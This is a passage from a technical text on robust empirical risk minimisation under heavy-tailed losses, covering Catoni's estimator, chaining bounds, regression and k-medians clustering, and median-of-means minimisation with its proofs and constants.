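The gap between $\eta^{2/3}$ and $\eta\log(1/\eta)$ matters only when corruption is rare. Ignoring constants, both are about 0.046 at $\eta=1\%$, but at $\eta=0.01\%$ they are 0.0022 and 0.0009.

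For symmetric distributions the skewness term vanishes, so short blocks do no harm. When $K$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, the median of means has an error of order $\eta$ for a class of symmetric distributions that includes the Gaussian and Student's $t$ with finite variance. On Gaussian data this is smaller than the error of the trimmed mean, which is of order $\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$.

| Distributions | Blocks $K$ | Median of means | Trimmed mean |
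|---|---|---|---|
| $p$-th moment, $1<p\le2$ | $\log(1/\delta)+\eta n$ | $\eta^{(p-1)/p}$ | $\eta^{(p-1)/p}$ |
| Sub-exponential | $\eta^{2/3}n$ | $\eta^{2/3}$ | $\eta\log(1/\eta)$ |
| Gaussian | fixed fraction of $n$ | $\eta$ | $\eta\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)}$ |

The median of means achieves these rates only if $K$ is chosen for the distribution class. If $K$ is set for heavy tails but the data are Gaussian, an adversary can still force an error of order $\sqrt\eta$.

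## Minimising Catoni's estimate of the risk

Catoni's estimator deals with one predictor at a time. Brownlees and colleagues apply it to every function in the class. For each $f$ they solve

$$\hat r_f(\mu)=\frac1{n\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^n\phi\big(\alpha(f(X_i)-\mu)\big)=0$$

for $\mu$, call the solution $\hat\mu_f$, and choose the function $\hat f$ with the smallest $\hat\mu_f$. Ordinary ERM is the limit as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, since $\phi(x)$ is then close to $x$ and $\hat\mu_f$ close to the plain average.

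The method uses the same $\alpha$ for every function $f$ in the class, and setting it requires a known number $v$ that bounds the variance of $f(X)$ for all of them. The bound has to cover the predictor whose loss varies most, even if nobody would choose it. If the insurer adds one such predictor, whose loss has a hundred times the variance of the others, $\alpha$ falls by a factor of ten and the guarantee for the whole class becomes ten times worse.

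### Finite classes and covers

For a class of $N$ functions the union bound is enough. If we set $\alpha$ so that each estimate fails with probability at most $\delta/N$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F}|\hat\mu_f-R(f)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2N/\delta)}{n-2\log(2N/\delta)}} .$$

With $n=10{,}000$, $v=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 functions, the right-hand side is 0.046, the same as the Gaussian-type figure for this case. The excess risk of $\hat f$ is at most twice this value, or 0.092.

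Infinite classes need more work, but a simple argument covers some of them. Adding a constant $\varepsilon$ to every loss moves the root of the equation by exactly $\varepsilon$, and raising any loss can only raise the root. So if two functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every possible observation, so do their Catoni estimates. We can therefore apply the union bound to a cover of the class at distance $\varepsilon$ and add $2\varepsilon$ to the error.

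This one-scale argument gives a loose bound for rich classes. If the logarithm of the covering number grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$, as it does for functions on an interval with bounded values and bounded second derivatives, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives an error of order $n^{-2/5}$, whereas chaining would give $n^{-1/2}$. Chaining relies on the errors of two similar functions being nearly equal. This is easy to prove for averages, because the difference of two averages is itself an average. But a Catoni estimate is the root of an equation, and the difference between two roots has no such simple form. Most of the proof in the 2015 paper deals with this difficulty.

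### The two theorems

The first theorem measures the distance between two functions in two ways:

$$d(f,f')=\big(\mathbb E(f(X)-f'(X))^2\big)^{1/2},\qquad D(f,f')=\sup_x|f(x)-f'(x)| .$$

The mean-square distance $d$ can be small even if the functions differ a lot on rare observations. The supremum distance $D$ cannot.

**Theorem 1.** Let $\delta<1/3$. With probability at least $1-3\delta$,

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le6\Big(\alpha v+\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n\alpha}\Big)+L\log\frac2\delta\,\big(n^{-1/2}\gamma_2(\mathcal F,d)+n^{-1}\gamma_1(\mathcal F,D)\big),$$

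provided that the right-hand side is at most $1/\alpha$. Here $L$ is a universal constant.

The first bracket comes from estimating the risk of the single function $f^*$, so it does not depend on the size of the class. It has the same two parts as in the one-mean problem, a bias from truncation and a random fluctuation. With $\alpha=\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/(nv)}$, the whole first term equals $12\sqrt{2v\log(1/\delta)/n}$. With $\alpha=\sqrt{2/(nv)}$, which does not depend on $\delta$, it equals $6\sqrt{2v/n}\,(1+\log(1/\delta))$.

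The second bracket measures the complexity of the class. Its main part, $\gamma_2(\mathcal F,d)/\sqrt n$, has the same form as the classical bound for losses in $[0,1]$, although the losses here may have no finite moment above the second. The functional $\gamma_1$ under the supremum distance is larger, but it is divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. Since $\gamma_1$ must still be finite, the losses of any two predictors must differ by a bounded amount.

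Both functionals need the convention that the whole class forms a single cell at stage 0 of the partitions. *Tail bounds via generic chaining* (Dirksen, 2013) imposes the equivalent condition. If stage 0 could have two cells, a class of two functions would have $\gamma_2=0$, and the bound would omit the fluctuation between them. For the constant predictions $c\in[0,1]$ under absolute loss, the convention raises the bound on $\gamma_2$ from 0.99 to 1.49 and gives $\gamma_1\le1.78$.

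The side condition compares the bound with $1/\alpha$, which is roughly the distance from the centre at which truncation starts to matter. With the first choice of $\alpha$, $1/\alpha$ grows like $\sqrt n$ while the bound shrinks, so the condition holds once the sample is large enough.

The theorem's constants are so large that only its rates are informative. The published proof gives $L\approx532$. For the constant predictions, with $v=1$ and a total failure probability of 5%, the side condition holds from about 11,000 observations. The bound is then about 37, although the excess risk in this class never exceeds 1. The bound falls below 1 only at about 15 million observations. Its first term alone is 0.34 at $n=10{,}000$. At that sample size, the union bound gives a better guarantee than 0.34 for any finite class of up to $10^{60}$ functions.

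**Theorem 2** does without the supremum distance. It uses the empirical distance $d_X$, the root mean square difference on the sample. Since $d_X$ is random, so is $\gamma_2(\mathcal F,d_X)$, and the theorem refers to a number $\Gamma_\delta$ that this quantity exceeds with probability at most $\delta/8$. With probability at least $1-3\delta$,

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le6\Big(\alpha v+\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n\alpha}\Big)+K_0\max\big(\Gamma_\delta,\operatorname{diam}_d\mathcal F\big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\delta)}{n}},$$

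again provided that the right-hand side is at most $1/\alpha$, and with $K_0$ a universal constant. The logarithm now appears under a square root, as for Gaussian data. But $\Gamma_\delta$ also depends on $\delta$, and for heavy-tailed losses it can grow quickly as $\delta$ shrinks.

### The proof: a single centre for all functions

The proof evaluates every function's equation at one fixed centre $\mu_0$, where $\hat r_f(\mu_0)$ is an average of $n$ independent terms. This avoids comparing the equations' roots.

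The first step relates the equation to the risk. Let $\bar r_f(\mu)=\frac1\alpha\mathbb E\,\phi(\alpha(f(X)-\mu))$ be the expected value of $\hat r_f(\mu)$, and write $x=R(f)-\mu$. Jensen's inequality and the upper bound on $\phi$ give

$$e^{\alpha\bar r_f(\mu)}\le1+\alpha x+\frac{\alpha^2}2(v+x^2),$$

and the lower bound on $\phi$ gives the mirror image. Since $1+u\le e^u$, it follows that

$$x-\frac\alpha2(v+x^2)\ \le\ \bar r_f(\mu)\ \le\ x+\frac\alpha2(v+x^2).$$

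The expected equation thus lies between two parabolas, both close to the straight line $R(f)-\mu$ when $\mu$ is not too far from the risk.

Suppose we know that $\bar r_f(\mu)\le\varepsilon$ at some $\mu$. By the left-hand inequality, the lower parabola is also at most $\varepsilon$ there. If $\alpha^2v+2\alpha\varepsilon\le1$, the parabola crosses the level $\varepsilon$ at two values of $x$, and the smaller of them is at most $\alpha v+2\varepsilon$. So $x$ lies either below the smaller crossing or above the larger one. We can rule out the second case, because $\bar r_f$ never decreases as $x$ grows and it is above $\varepsilon$ between the crossings. Hence

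$$R(f)\le\mu+\alpha v+2\varepsilon .$$

It remains to find a $\mu$ at which $\bar r_{\hat f}$ is small. Let $A=\alpha v+2\log(1/\delta)/(n\alpha)$ and $\mu_0=R(f^*)+A$. Catoni's bound for the single function $f^*$ puts $\hat\mu_{f^*}$ within $A$ of $R(f^*)$ with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Since $\hat f$ has the smallest estimate,

$$\hat\mu_{\hat f}\le\hat\mu_{f^*}\le\mu_0 .$$

The function $\hat r_{\hat f}$ decreases in $\mu$ and is zero at $\hat\mu_{\hat f}$, so $\hat r_{\hat f}(\mu_0)\le0$. The proof uses the fact that $\hat f$ minimises Catoni's estimate only in this step.

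Now let $G_f=\hat r_f(\mu_0)-\bar r_f(\mu_0)$ and split

$$\bar r_{\hat f}(\mu_0)=\hat r_{\hat f}(\mu_0)+\big[\bar r_{f^*}(\mu_0)-\hat r_{f^*}(\mu_0)\big]+\big[G_{f^*}-G_{\hat f}\big].$$

The first term is at most 0. In the middle bracket, $\bar r_{f^*}(\mu_0)$ is at most 0 because $\mu_0$ lies beyond the root of the expected equation. Also, $-\hat r_{f^*}(\mu_0)\le2A$, because $\hat r_{f^*}$ changes no faster than $\mu$ does and has its root within $2A$ of $\mu_0$. The last bracket is at most $Q$, a level that $\sup_f|G_f-G_{f^*}|$ exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. So $\bar r_{\hat f}(\mu_0)\le2A+Q$, and the first step with $\varepsilon=2A+Q$ gives

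$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le A+\alpha v+2(2A+Q)\le6A+2Q .$$

This accounts for the factor 6, the total failure probability $3\delta$ and the side condition $6A+2Q\le1/\alpha$, which guarantees that the parabola has its two crossings.

### The proof: chaining

The remaining task is to bound $Q$. The slope of $\phi$ is never more than 1; for $x\ge0$ it equals $(1+x)/(1+x+x^2/2)$. Truncation therefore never increases the difference between two losses. Each of the $n$ independent terms that make up $G_f-G_{f'}$ is at most $2D(f,f')/n$ and has variance at most $d(f,f')^2/n^2$, so Bernstein's inequality gives

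$$\mathbb P\big(|G_f-G_{f'}|>t\big)\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{nt^2}{2d(f,f')^2+\frac43D(f,f')\,t}\Big).$$

The tail is Gaussian for small $t$, where the first term in the denominator dominates, but only exponential for large $t$, where the other term dominates.

Chaining now works as it does for averages. At stage $j$ there are at most $2^{2^{j+1}}$ different steps between representatives of successive cells, and the logarithm of this number is of order $2^j$. The largest of that many variables with Bernstein tails is of order $2^{j/2}d/\sqrt n+2^jD/n$, where $d$ and $D$ stand for the diameters of the cells in these two distances. Summing over the stages gives $\gamma_2(\mathcal F,d)/\sqrt n+\gamma_1(\mathcal F,D)/n$. One then proves that the supremum has an exponential tail on the scale of this sum, which is why the factor $\log(2/\delta)$ multiplies both terms.

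The chaining step also contains an index error. It defines the cells of stage $j$ from partitions of stage $j-1$, then bounds them by diameters from stage $j$. Correcting the index multiplies $L$ by at most three and does not affect the rate.

Dirksen's chaining theorem for variables with the same kind of tail gives a sharper result. The confidence level multiplies only the diameters of the class:

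$$Q\le C\Big[n^{-1/2}\gamma_2(\mathcal F,d)+n^{-1}\gamma_1(\mathcal F,D)+\operatorname{diam}_d(\mathcal F)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n}+\operatorname{diam}_D(\mathcal F)\,\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n\Big].$$

At a failure probability of one in a million, the 2015 theorem multiplies the whole complexity of the class by 14.5. Dirksen's version multiplies the complexity by a constant factor and the mean-square diameter by 3.7. Using his theorem in the proof would restore sub-Gaussian dependence on $\delta$ up to a term of order $\log(1/\delta)/n$.

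The proof of Theorem 2 uses symmetrisation, with a second sample and random signs. Once the data are fixed, only the signs are random, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the tail of a signed sum by a Gaussian tail whose width depends on the sum of squares. Chaining therefore uses the empirical distance $d_X$ rather than the supremum distance, and produces $\gamma_2(\mathcal F,d_X)/\sqrt n$. Replacing the true process by the signed one also requires that, for each $f$, $G_f-G_{f^*}$ is large with probability at most one half. Chebyshev's inequality ensures this, and its use introduces the diameter in the theorem.

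Both arguments use truncation only through the slope of $\phi$, so they lose any benefit truncation might have for the differences. The differences of plain averages satisfy the same Bernstein inequality.

### Absolute loss

In the regression examples, $\mathcal G$ is a class of predictors with bounded values, and $\Delta$ is its diameter in the supremum distance. With absolute loss, the supremum distance between losses is at most that between predictors, even if claims are unbounded, so Theorem 1 applies. If $\mathbb EY^2\le\sigma^2$ and no prediction exceeds $B$ in absolute value, we can take $v=2\sigma^2+2B^2$. Suppose also that the integral of $\log N(\mathcal G,\varepsilon)$ over $\varepsilon\le\Delta$, with covering numbers in the supremum distance, is finite. For large enough $n$,

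$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le12\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(1/\delta)}n}+C\log\frac2\delta\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}\int_0^\Delta\sqrt{\log N_d(\mathcal G,\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon+O\Big(\frac1n\Big)\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-3\delta$, where $N_d$ counts covers in mean-square distance. Apart from the dependence on $\delta$, this is Dudley's entropy bound for a response that has only a second moment. Share returns, whose tail index is near 3, satisfy the condition.

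The predictions must be bounded, however. For linear predictors $g(z)=\langle w,z\rangle$ this means that the inputs $z$ must be bounded too. If they are not, any two different linear predictors are infinitely far apart in the supremum distance and the theorem gives nothing. Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *$\ell_1$-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions*, handle heavy-tailed inputs by changing the objective. They choose the $w$ that minimises

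$$\frac1{n\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^n\phi\big(\alpha\,|Y_i-\langle w,Z_i\rangle|\big),$$

which is an average of truncated losses, with no equation to solve for each $w$. They take a cover of the set of coefficients at the single scale $1/n$, and when moving from $w$ to the nearest point of the cover, they need only the first two moments of $\|Z\|$. For coefficients in a ball in $h$ dimensions the excess risk is of order $\sqrt{h\log n/n}$ with high probability, assuming that $\|Z\|^2$ and the squared residuals have finite expectations.

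Zhang and Zhou's simpler objective truncates losses towards zero instead of towards a centre near the risk, so their bound depends on the second moment of the loss instead of its variance. The second moment can be much larger, as with a loss of mean 10 and variance 1, whose second moment is 101. Zhang and Zhou also prove a guarantee for ordinary ERM when the inputs are bounded.

### Squared loss

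Under squared loss with unbounded claims the supremum distance is infinite, so Theorem 1 is useless. Theorem 2 still applies if $\mathbb EY^4\le\sigma^2$, which makes the variance of the loss finite. Assume that no prediction exceeds $\Delta$ in absolute value. The empirical distance then satisfies

$$d_X(f,f')\le2\sqrt2\,\sup_z|g(z)-g'(z)|\,\Big(\Delta^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nY_i^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

To find $\Gamma_\delta$ we need an upper bound on the average of the $Y_i^2$ that fails with probability at most $\delta/8$. This is a plain average of heavy-tailed variables, and with only a fourth moment of $Y$ the available tool is Chebyshev's inequality. It gives $\mathbb EY^2+\sqrt{8\sigma^2/(n\delta)}$, so the bound becomes

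$$12\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(1/\delta)}n}+C\sqrt{\log\frac8\delta}\;\sqrt{\frac{\Delta^2+\mathbb EY^2+\sqrt{8\sigma^2/(n\delta)}}{n}}\int_0^\Delta\sqrt{\log N(\mathcal G,\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon ,$$

with covering numbers in the supremum distance.

The paper's Corollary 9 states this bound with $8\sigma^2/(n\delta)$ where it should have the square root of that quantity. The line before the corollary has the square root, and the units require it because $\sigma^2$ bounds a fourth moment. Without the root, the term has the units of $Y^4$, while the terms next to it have those of $Y^2$.

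In either version, the bound no longer depends only logarithmically on $\delta$ when $\delta$ is well below $1/n$. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=\Delta=1$, the extra term $\sqrt{8\sigma^2/(n\delta)}$ is 0.28 at $\delta=1\%$, 2.8 at $\delta=1/n$ and 28 at one in a million. (The printed version gives 0.08, 8 and 800.) This term is under another square root in the bound, so going from 1% to one in a million multiplies the class term by at most about six, including the effect of the logarithm. Over the same range, the Chebyshev error of a plain average grows a hundredfold. The guarantee for squared loss is therefore much better than Chebyshev's but not sub-Gaussian. Zhang and Zhou cite this result as a limitation and do not count it as a high-probability bound.

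The extra term arises because the proof measures distance with raw losses. After the Lipschitz step, one very large claim can inflate every distance on the sample, even though the estimator truncates that claim.

### Clustering

The third application is clustering, or vector quantisation, which represents a random point $X$ in $\mathbb R^h$ by the nearest of $k$ centres $y_1,\dots,y_k$. The aim is to choose the centres that minimise the expected distance $\mathbb E\min_j\|X-y_j\|$. The paper calls this problem k-means, but it is usually called k-medians because the loss is the distance rather than its square.

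With unsquared distance, moving each centre by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$, however far away $X$ is. If all centres lie in a ball of radius $\rho$, a cover of that ball yields a cover of the class with at most $(4\rho/\varepsilon)^{hk}$ members, both functionals are finite, and Theorem 1 applies. Brownlees and colleagues assume a known bound $V$ on $\mathbb E\|X-\mathbb EX\|^2$ and a known $\rho$, set $\alpha=\sqrt{2/(nkV)}$, and obtain for $n\ge h$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an excess risk of at most

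$$C_\rho\log\frac1\delta\Big(\sqrt{\frac{Vk}n}+\sqrt{\frac{hk}n}\Big)+O\Big(\frac1n\Big).$$

The first $k$ is unnecessary. It comes from bounding the variance of the distance to the nearest centre by the sum of the variances of the distances to each of the $k$ centres. But the distance to the nearest centre changes by at most $\|x-x'\|$ when $x$ moves to $x'$, so its variance is at most $\frac12\mathbb E\|X-X'\|^2=\mathbb E\|X-\mathbb EX\|^2\le V$, where $X'$ is an independent copy of $X$. With $\alpha=\sqrt{2/(nV)}$ the first term becomes $\sqrt{V/n}$.

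The paper compares this result with one for plain averages in *Moment-based Uniform Deviation Bounds for k-means and Friends* (Telgarsky and Dasgupta, 2013). They assume that $\|X\|$ has $r\ge4$ finite moments and find that the gap between sample cost and true cost shrinks like $n^{\min\{-1/4,\,-1/2+2/r\}}$. The rate is $n^{-1/4}$ for up to eight moments, $n^{-3/8}$ for sixteen, and approaches $n^{-1/2}$ only as $r$ goes to infinity. The 2015 theorem reaches $n^{-1/2}$ with only two finite moments.

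The comparison overstates the newer result's advantage, because Telgarsky and Dasgupta use squared distance instead of distance. Four moments of $\|X\|$ give the squared distance a finite variance, just as two do for the distance, so the two assumptions on the loss are about equally strong. The rates still differ, since with four moments their bound decays as $n^{-1/4}$ and the 2015 bound as $n^{-1/2}$. However, their bound holds for every set of centres whose cost is below a chosen reference value, including the output of a heuristic such as Lloyd's algorithm, while the 2015 theorem requires a minimiser of Catoni's estimate. *Uniform Deviation Bounds for Unbounded Loss Functions like k-Means* (2017) later closed the gap for plain averages, reaching $n^{-1/2}$ for squared distance under weak assumptions on the distribution.

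Brownlees and colleagues state that their method extends to squared distance in the same way as squared-loss regression, which would require four moments. Klochkov, Kroshnin and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Robust k-means Clustering for Distributions with Two Moments*, show that two are enough. They subtract $\|x\|^2$ from the squared distance, which leaves

$$\min_j\big(\|y_j\|^2-2\langle x,y_j\rangle\big).$$

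The subtracted part does not depend on the centres, so the best centres stay the same. The remaining loss grows only linearly in $\|x\|$, and its variance is finite as soon as $\mathbb E\|X\|^2$ is. Minimising a median-of-means estimate of it gives an excess risk of order

$$\rho\big(\rho+\sqrt{\mathbb E\|X\|^2}\big)\Big(\frac k{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n}\Big),$$

with no dependence on the dimension and a logarithm under the square root.

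The same subtraction helps in squared-loss regression. Replacing $(g(Z)-Y)^2$ by $g(Z)^2-2g(Z)Y$ does not change which predictor is best, and if predictions are bounded, the new loss has finite variance whenever $\mathbb EY^2$ is finite. ERM selects the same predictor with either loss, since the average of $Y_i^2$ is the same for all predictors. Catoni's estimate is not linear, so it can rank the predictors differently after the subtraction. The proof of Theorem 2 still works for the new loss, but bounding the average of the $Y_i^2$ with only two moments of $Y$ makes the dependence on $\delta$ worse. The fourth-moment assumption is thus needed to estimate each risk, although choosing a predictor requires only the differences between risks.

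The bound $\rho$ on the centres is harder to remove. Klochkov and colleagues give an example with two centres on the real line, where $X$ equals $\sqrt n$ with probability $1/n$ and 0 otherwise. The best pair of centres, 0 and $\sqrt n$, has no error. In about 37% of samples every observation is 0, so centres chosen from the sample miss the far point. With a single centre at 0, the expected squared distance is $\mathbb EX^2=1$, however large $n$ is. The example is consistent with their theorem because $\rho$ is at least $\sqrt n$ here.

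### A version with one distance

Li and Wang (2022), in *On Catoni's M-Estimation*, object that Theorem 1 needs two distances and propose a bound with one. They measure the distance between two functions by the largest difference, over all possible samples, between the errors $R(f)-\hat\mu_f$ and $R(f')-\hat\mu_{f'}$. By the shifting argument for covers, this is at most $2D(f,f')$. They count brackets instead of balls, a bracket being a pair of bounds that enclose an error from below and above, and they require that the number of brackets of width $\kappa$ be at most $C\exp(M\kappa^{-r})$ for some $r>0$ and all $\kappa\le n$. Under this assumption and the usual variance bound they state that, for $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1,

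$$\mathbb P\big(R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\ge n^2\varepsilon\big)\le C_3\exp\big(-n\varepsilon^2/C_4\big),$$

provided that $\varepsilon$ satisfies a further condition.

That condition makes the result nearly empty. Among other things, it requires $n^{3/2}\varepsilon^2\ge C_1n^{1/2}$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least $\sqrt{C_1/n}$ and the threshold $n^2\varepsilon$ is at least $\sqrt{C_1}\,n^{3/2}$. At $n=10{,}000$, the theorem bounds only the probability that the excess risk exceeds a threshold of at least a million times $\sqrt{C_1}$. Because the threshold grows with $n$ for every permitted $\varepsilon$, the theorem cannot show that the excess risk tends to zero.

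The proof also has a gap. Catoni's sub-Gaussian bound holds for an $\alpha$ tuned to one value of $\delta$. Li and Wang rewrite it as a tail bound for all deviations at once and apply it at many levels of a chain, although the estimator uses the same $\alpha$ at every level. Their paper therefore does not improve on Theorem 1, even though the paper's assumptions are simpler to state.

### Questions the 2015 paper left open

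Both theorems assume a known $v$. For clustering, Brownlees and colleagues suggest estimating $V$ and $\rho$ or letting the assumed values grow with the sample, but they do not analyse either option. The same difficulty arises when estimating a single mean. *Berry-Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* (2026) describes $\alpha$ as inconvenient to select when the variance is unknown, and therefore studies a self-normalised version of the estimator. The theorems do not cover losses without a variance, but *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2023) extends the approach to them.

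The rate $n^{-1/2}$ is close to the best possible for general classes, even with bounded responses. For particular problems such as linear regression, other methods do better, with an excess risk of order $h/n$ in $h$ dimensions. The factor-two inequality cannot give such rates when the losses are noisy, because even a single risk can only be estimated to within an error of order $\sqrt{v/n}$. This error remains in the first term of the 2015 proof.

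Brownlees and colleagues also considered estimating the risk by the median of means, which doesn't require knowing $v$. Lerasle and Oliveira had already minimised this estimate in several learning problems, but proving entropy bounds for its minimiser, like those Theorems 1 and 2 give for Catoni's estimate, remained "a challenge". Three years later, in *Uniform bounds for robust mean estimators*, Minsker (2018) bounded the uniform deviation of a family of estimators that includes both the median of means and Catoni's.

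## Minimising the median of means

Catoni's estimate needs a variance bound that covers every function in the class, whereas the median of means needs only a number of blocks $K$. Let $\hat\mu_f$ now be the median of means of the losses of $f$, with the same $K$ blocks of $m=n/K$ observations for every function. The method picks the $\hat f$ with the smallest $\hat\mu_f$. With $K=1$ this is ordinary ERM.

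The variance bound $v$ appears in the guarantee, but the method does not use it. Adding one very noisy predictor to the class lowers Catoni's $\alpha$, which changes every Catoni estimate, but it leaves the median-of-means estimates for the other predictors unchanged. The median-of-means guarantee for the class still worsens, because the method may underestimate the noisy predictor's risk and choose it.

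### Why the 2015 proof does not carry over

The proof for Catoni's estimate works because $\phi$ has slope at most 1, so for two functions with similar losses, the left-hand sides of their equations are close at the fixed centre $\mu_0$. The median also solves an equation, $\sum_j\operatorname{sign}(\bar f_j-\mu)=0$, where $\bar f_j$ is the average of $f$ over block $j$. But the sign function jumps at zero, so if the averages of two functions over a block lie on opposite sides of $\mu_0$, their terms differ by 2, however close the functions are. Chaining needs differences that shrink with the distance between functions, so it fails here.

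We cannot work with differences of medians either, because the median of a difference is not the difference of the medians. Suppose that on three blocks $f$ averages 1, 2 and 3, and $f'$ averages 3, 1 and 2. Both medians are 2, so the functions tie. But the blockwise differences $f-f'$ are $-2$, 1 and 1, and their median is 1, which favours $f'$.

### Two early methods

In *Robust empirical mean Estimators*, Lerasle and Oliveira (2011) moved from estimating one mean to minimising a risk, which required what they call "a slightly more complicated construction". They applied it to density estimation, with squared and Kullback losses, and to regression with unbounded noise whose variance may depend on the inputs.

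Hsu and Sabato's generalised median of means selects a predictor without estimating risks. It runs an ordinary learning method on each block and returns whichever of the $K$ resulting predictors has the smallest median distance to the others. The distance can be any metric the user can compute.

Suppose that more than half of the $K$ predictors are good, meaning that they lie within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, $f^*$. Any two good predictors are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so each has a median distance of at most $2\varepsilon$ to the $K$ predictors. The method returns the predictor with the smallest median distance, so at least half of the predictors lie within $2\varepsilon$ of the one it returns. At least one of those is good, so the returned predictor is within $3\varepsilon$ of $f^*$. If each block produces a good predictor with probability at least $3/4$, the binomial step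 from the one-mean proof bounds the failure probability by $e^{-K/8}$.

However, each predictor is fitted to only $n/K$ observations. In linear regression with $h$ coefficients, this raises the excess risk from order $h/n$ to order $hK/n$. Since $K$ is of order $\log(1/\delta)$, the excess risk is of order $h\log(1/\delta)/n$.

### A uniform bound for losses with finite variance

Minimising the median of means avoids this multiplication. Let $\mathcal R_n$ be the Rademacher complexity of the class, and suppose that $f(X)$ has variance at most $v$ for every $f$. Then, with probability at least $1-e^{-K/8}$,

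$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|\hat\mu_f-R(f)|\le r,\qquad r=\max\Big(64\,\mathcal R_n,\ \sqrt{\frac{32\,vK}{n}}\Big).$$

Lecué, Lerasle and Mathieu (2018) studied this minimiser for classification in *Robust classification via MOM minimization*. Minsker notes that their proof gives a bound of this form for general classes, with unspecified constants. The constants here come from the following version of their proof.

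If $\hat\mu_f$ is more than $r$ away from $R(f)$, at least half of the $K$ blocks have $|\bar f_j-R(f)|>r$. It is therefore enough to show that, with high probability, no function in the class has $K/2$ or more such blocks.

**Smoothing the count.** The count jumps when a block average crosses the threshold. To remove the jump, let $\psi(t)$ be 0 for $|t|\le r/2$, 1 for $|t|\ge r$, and $2|t|/r-1$ in between. This function has slope at most $2/r$ and is at least 1 on every bad block. So the number of bad blocks for $f$ is at most

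$$\sum_{j=1}^K\mathbb E\,\psi(\bar f_j-R(f))+Z,\qquad Z=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{j=1}^K\Big[\psi(\bar f_j-R(f))-\mathbb E\,\psi(\bar f_j-R(f))\Big].$$

*Learning with a linear loss function* (2023) uses the same device for robust sparse principal component analysis.

Since $\psi$ is zero up to $r/2$ and never exceeds 1, its expectation is at most the probability that a block average differs from its mean by more than $r/2$. Chebyshev's inequality bounds this probability by $4v/(mr^2)$, which is at most $1/8$ because $r^2\ge32v/m$. The first sum is therefore at most $K/8$.

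**Bounded differences.** The $K$ blocks are independent, and replacing one block changes $Z$ by at most 1, however extreme the new observations are. McDiarmid's inequality for functions with this property gives

$$\mathbb P\big(Z\ge\mathbb EZ+K/4\big)\le e^{-2(K/4)^2/K}=e^{-K/8}.$$

**The expectation.** Symmetrisation with one random sign $s_j$ per block bounds $\mathbb EZ$ by twice the expected supremum of $\sum_js_j\psi(\bar f_j-R(f))$. The contraction principle says that applying a function of slope at most $2/r$ to each term increases such a supremum by at most the factor $2/r$. Hence

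$$\mathbb EZ\le\frac4r\,\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{j=1}^Ks_j\big(\bar f_j-R(f)\big).$$

We return from blocks to single observations by replacing $R(f)$ with the block averages of a second sample and symmetrising again, using one random sign per observation. The expected supremum is then at most $2K\mathcal R_n$, so $\mathbb EZ\le8K\mathcal R_n/r\le K/8$.

Adding the three parts shows that, with probability at least $1-e^{-K/8}$, the number of bad blocks is below $K/8+K/8+K/4=K/2$ for every function at once, which completes the proof.

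With $K=\lceil8\log(1/\delta)\rceil$, the excess risk of $\hat f$ is at most twice the larger of $64\,\mathcal R_n$ and about $16\sqrt{v\log(1/\delta)/n}$. This is at most the sum of a complexity term and a confidence term, and reducing $\delta$ from 5% to one in a million changes only the confidence term. In Theorem 1 of Brownlees and colleagues, by contrast, the factor $\log(2/\delta)$ multiplies the complexity of the class.

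The constants are also much smaller. For the constant predictions $c\in[0,1]$ under absolute loss, $\mathcal R_n\le1/(2\sqrt n)$. With $v=1$ and a failure probability of 5%, $K=24$ and the excess risk is at most $64/\sqrt n$. This bound falls below 1 at about 4,100 observations, compared with 15 million for the 2015 theorem.

The gain for squared loss is larger, because the 2015 bound's term $\sqrt{8\sigma^2/(n\delta)}$, which came from the average of the $Y_i^2$, disappears. In the Rademacher complexity, $Y_i^2$ appears with the same random sign for every predictor, so its contribution has mean zero. For the constant predictions we get

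$$\mathcal R_n\le\frac{\frac12+\sqrt{\mathbb EY^2}}{\sqrt n},$$

whatever $\delta$ is. Only $v$ still requires a fourth moment of $Y$.

### Heavy tails in the complexity term

The uniform bound can be poor because the Rademacher complexity is an expectation over untruncated losses. Suppose that 1,000 predictors have independent losses, each equal to 3,162 with probability one in ten million and 0 otherwise, so that each variance is about 1. A sample of 10,000 contains about one non-zero loss among all the predictors. That loss raises its predictor's average by 0.32, and $\mathcal R_n$ is about 0.12. The uniform bound is then about 8, whereas the union bound with $K=80$ blocks gives an error of 0.18 for any 1,000 functions with variance at most 1.

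A theorem in the survey by Lugosi and Mendelson combines the two arguments. It applies the union bound to a net, a finite set of functions that comes close to every member of the class, and uses Rademacher complexity only for differences between nearby functions. The size of the net may be exponential in $K$. If a finite class is small enough to serve as its own net, no differences remain and the complexity term disappears. This requires $K$ to be at least of order the logarithm of the class size, while the bounded-difference proof lets $K$ depend on $\delta$ alone. *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2025) also lets $K$ grow with the logarithm of a covering number, in a bound that covers losses with infinite variance.

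### Choosing the number of blocks

For clean data the proof suggests the same $K$ as for a single mean, and fewer blocks raise the failure probability.

Corrupted data require more blocks. If an adversary replaces $\eta n$ observations and $K\ge8\eta n$, at most $K/8$ blocks contain a replaced value. Using $K/8$ instead of $K/4$ in the bounded-difference step allows for these blocks, so the same $r$ holds with probability at least $1-e^{-K/32}$. If $K$ is at most $2\eta n$, the adversary can corrupt half of the blocks and make the estimate arbitrarily wrong.

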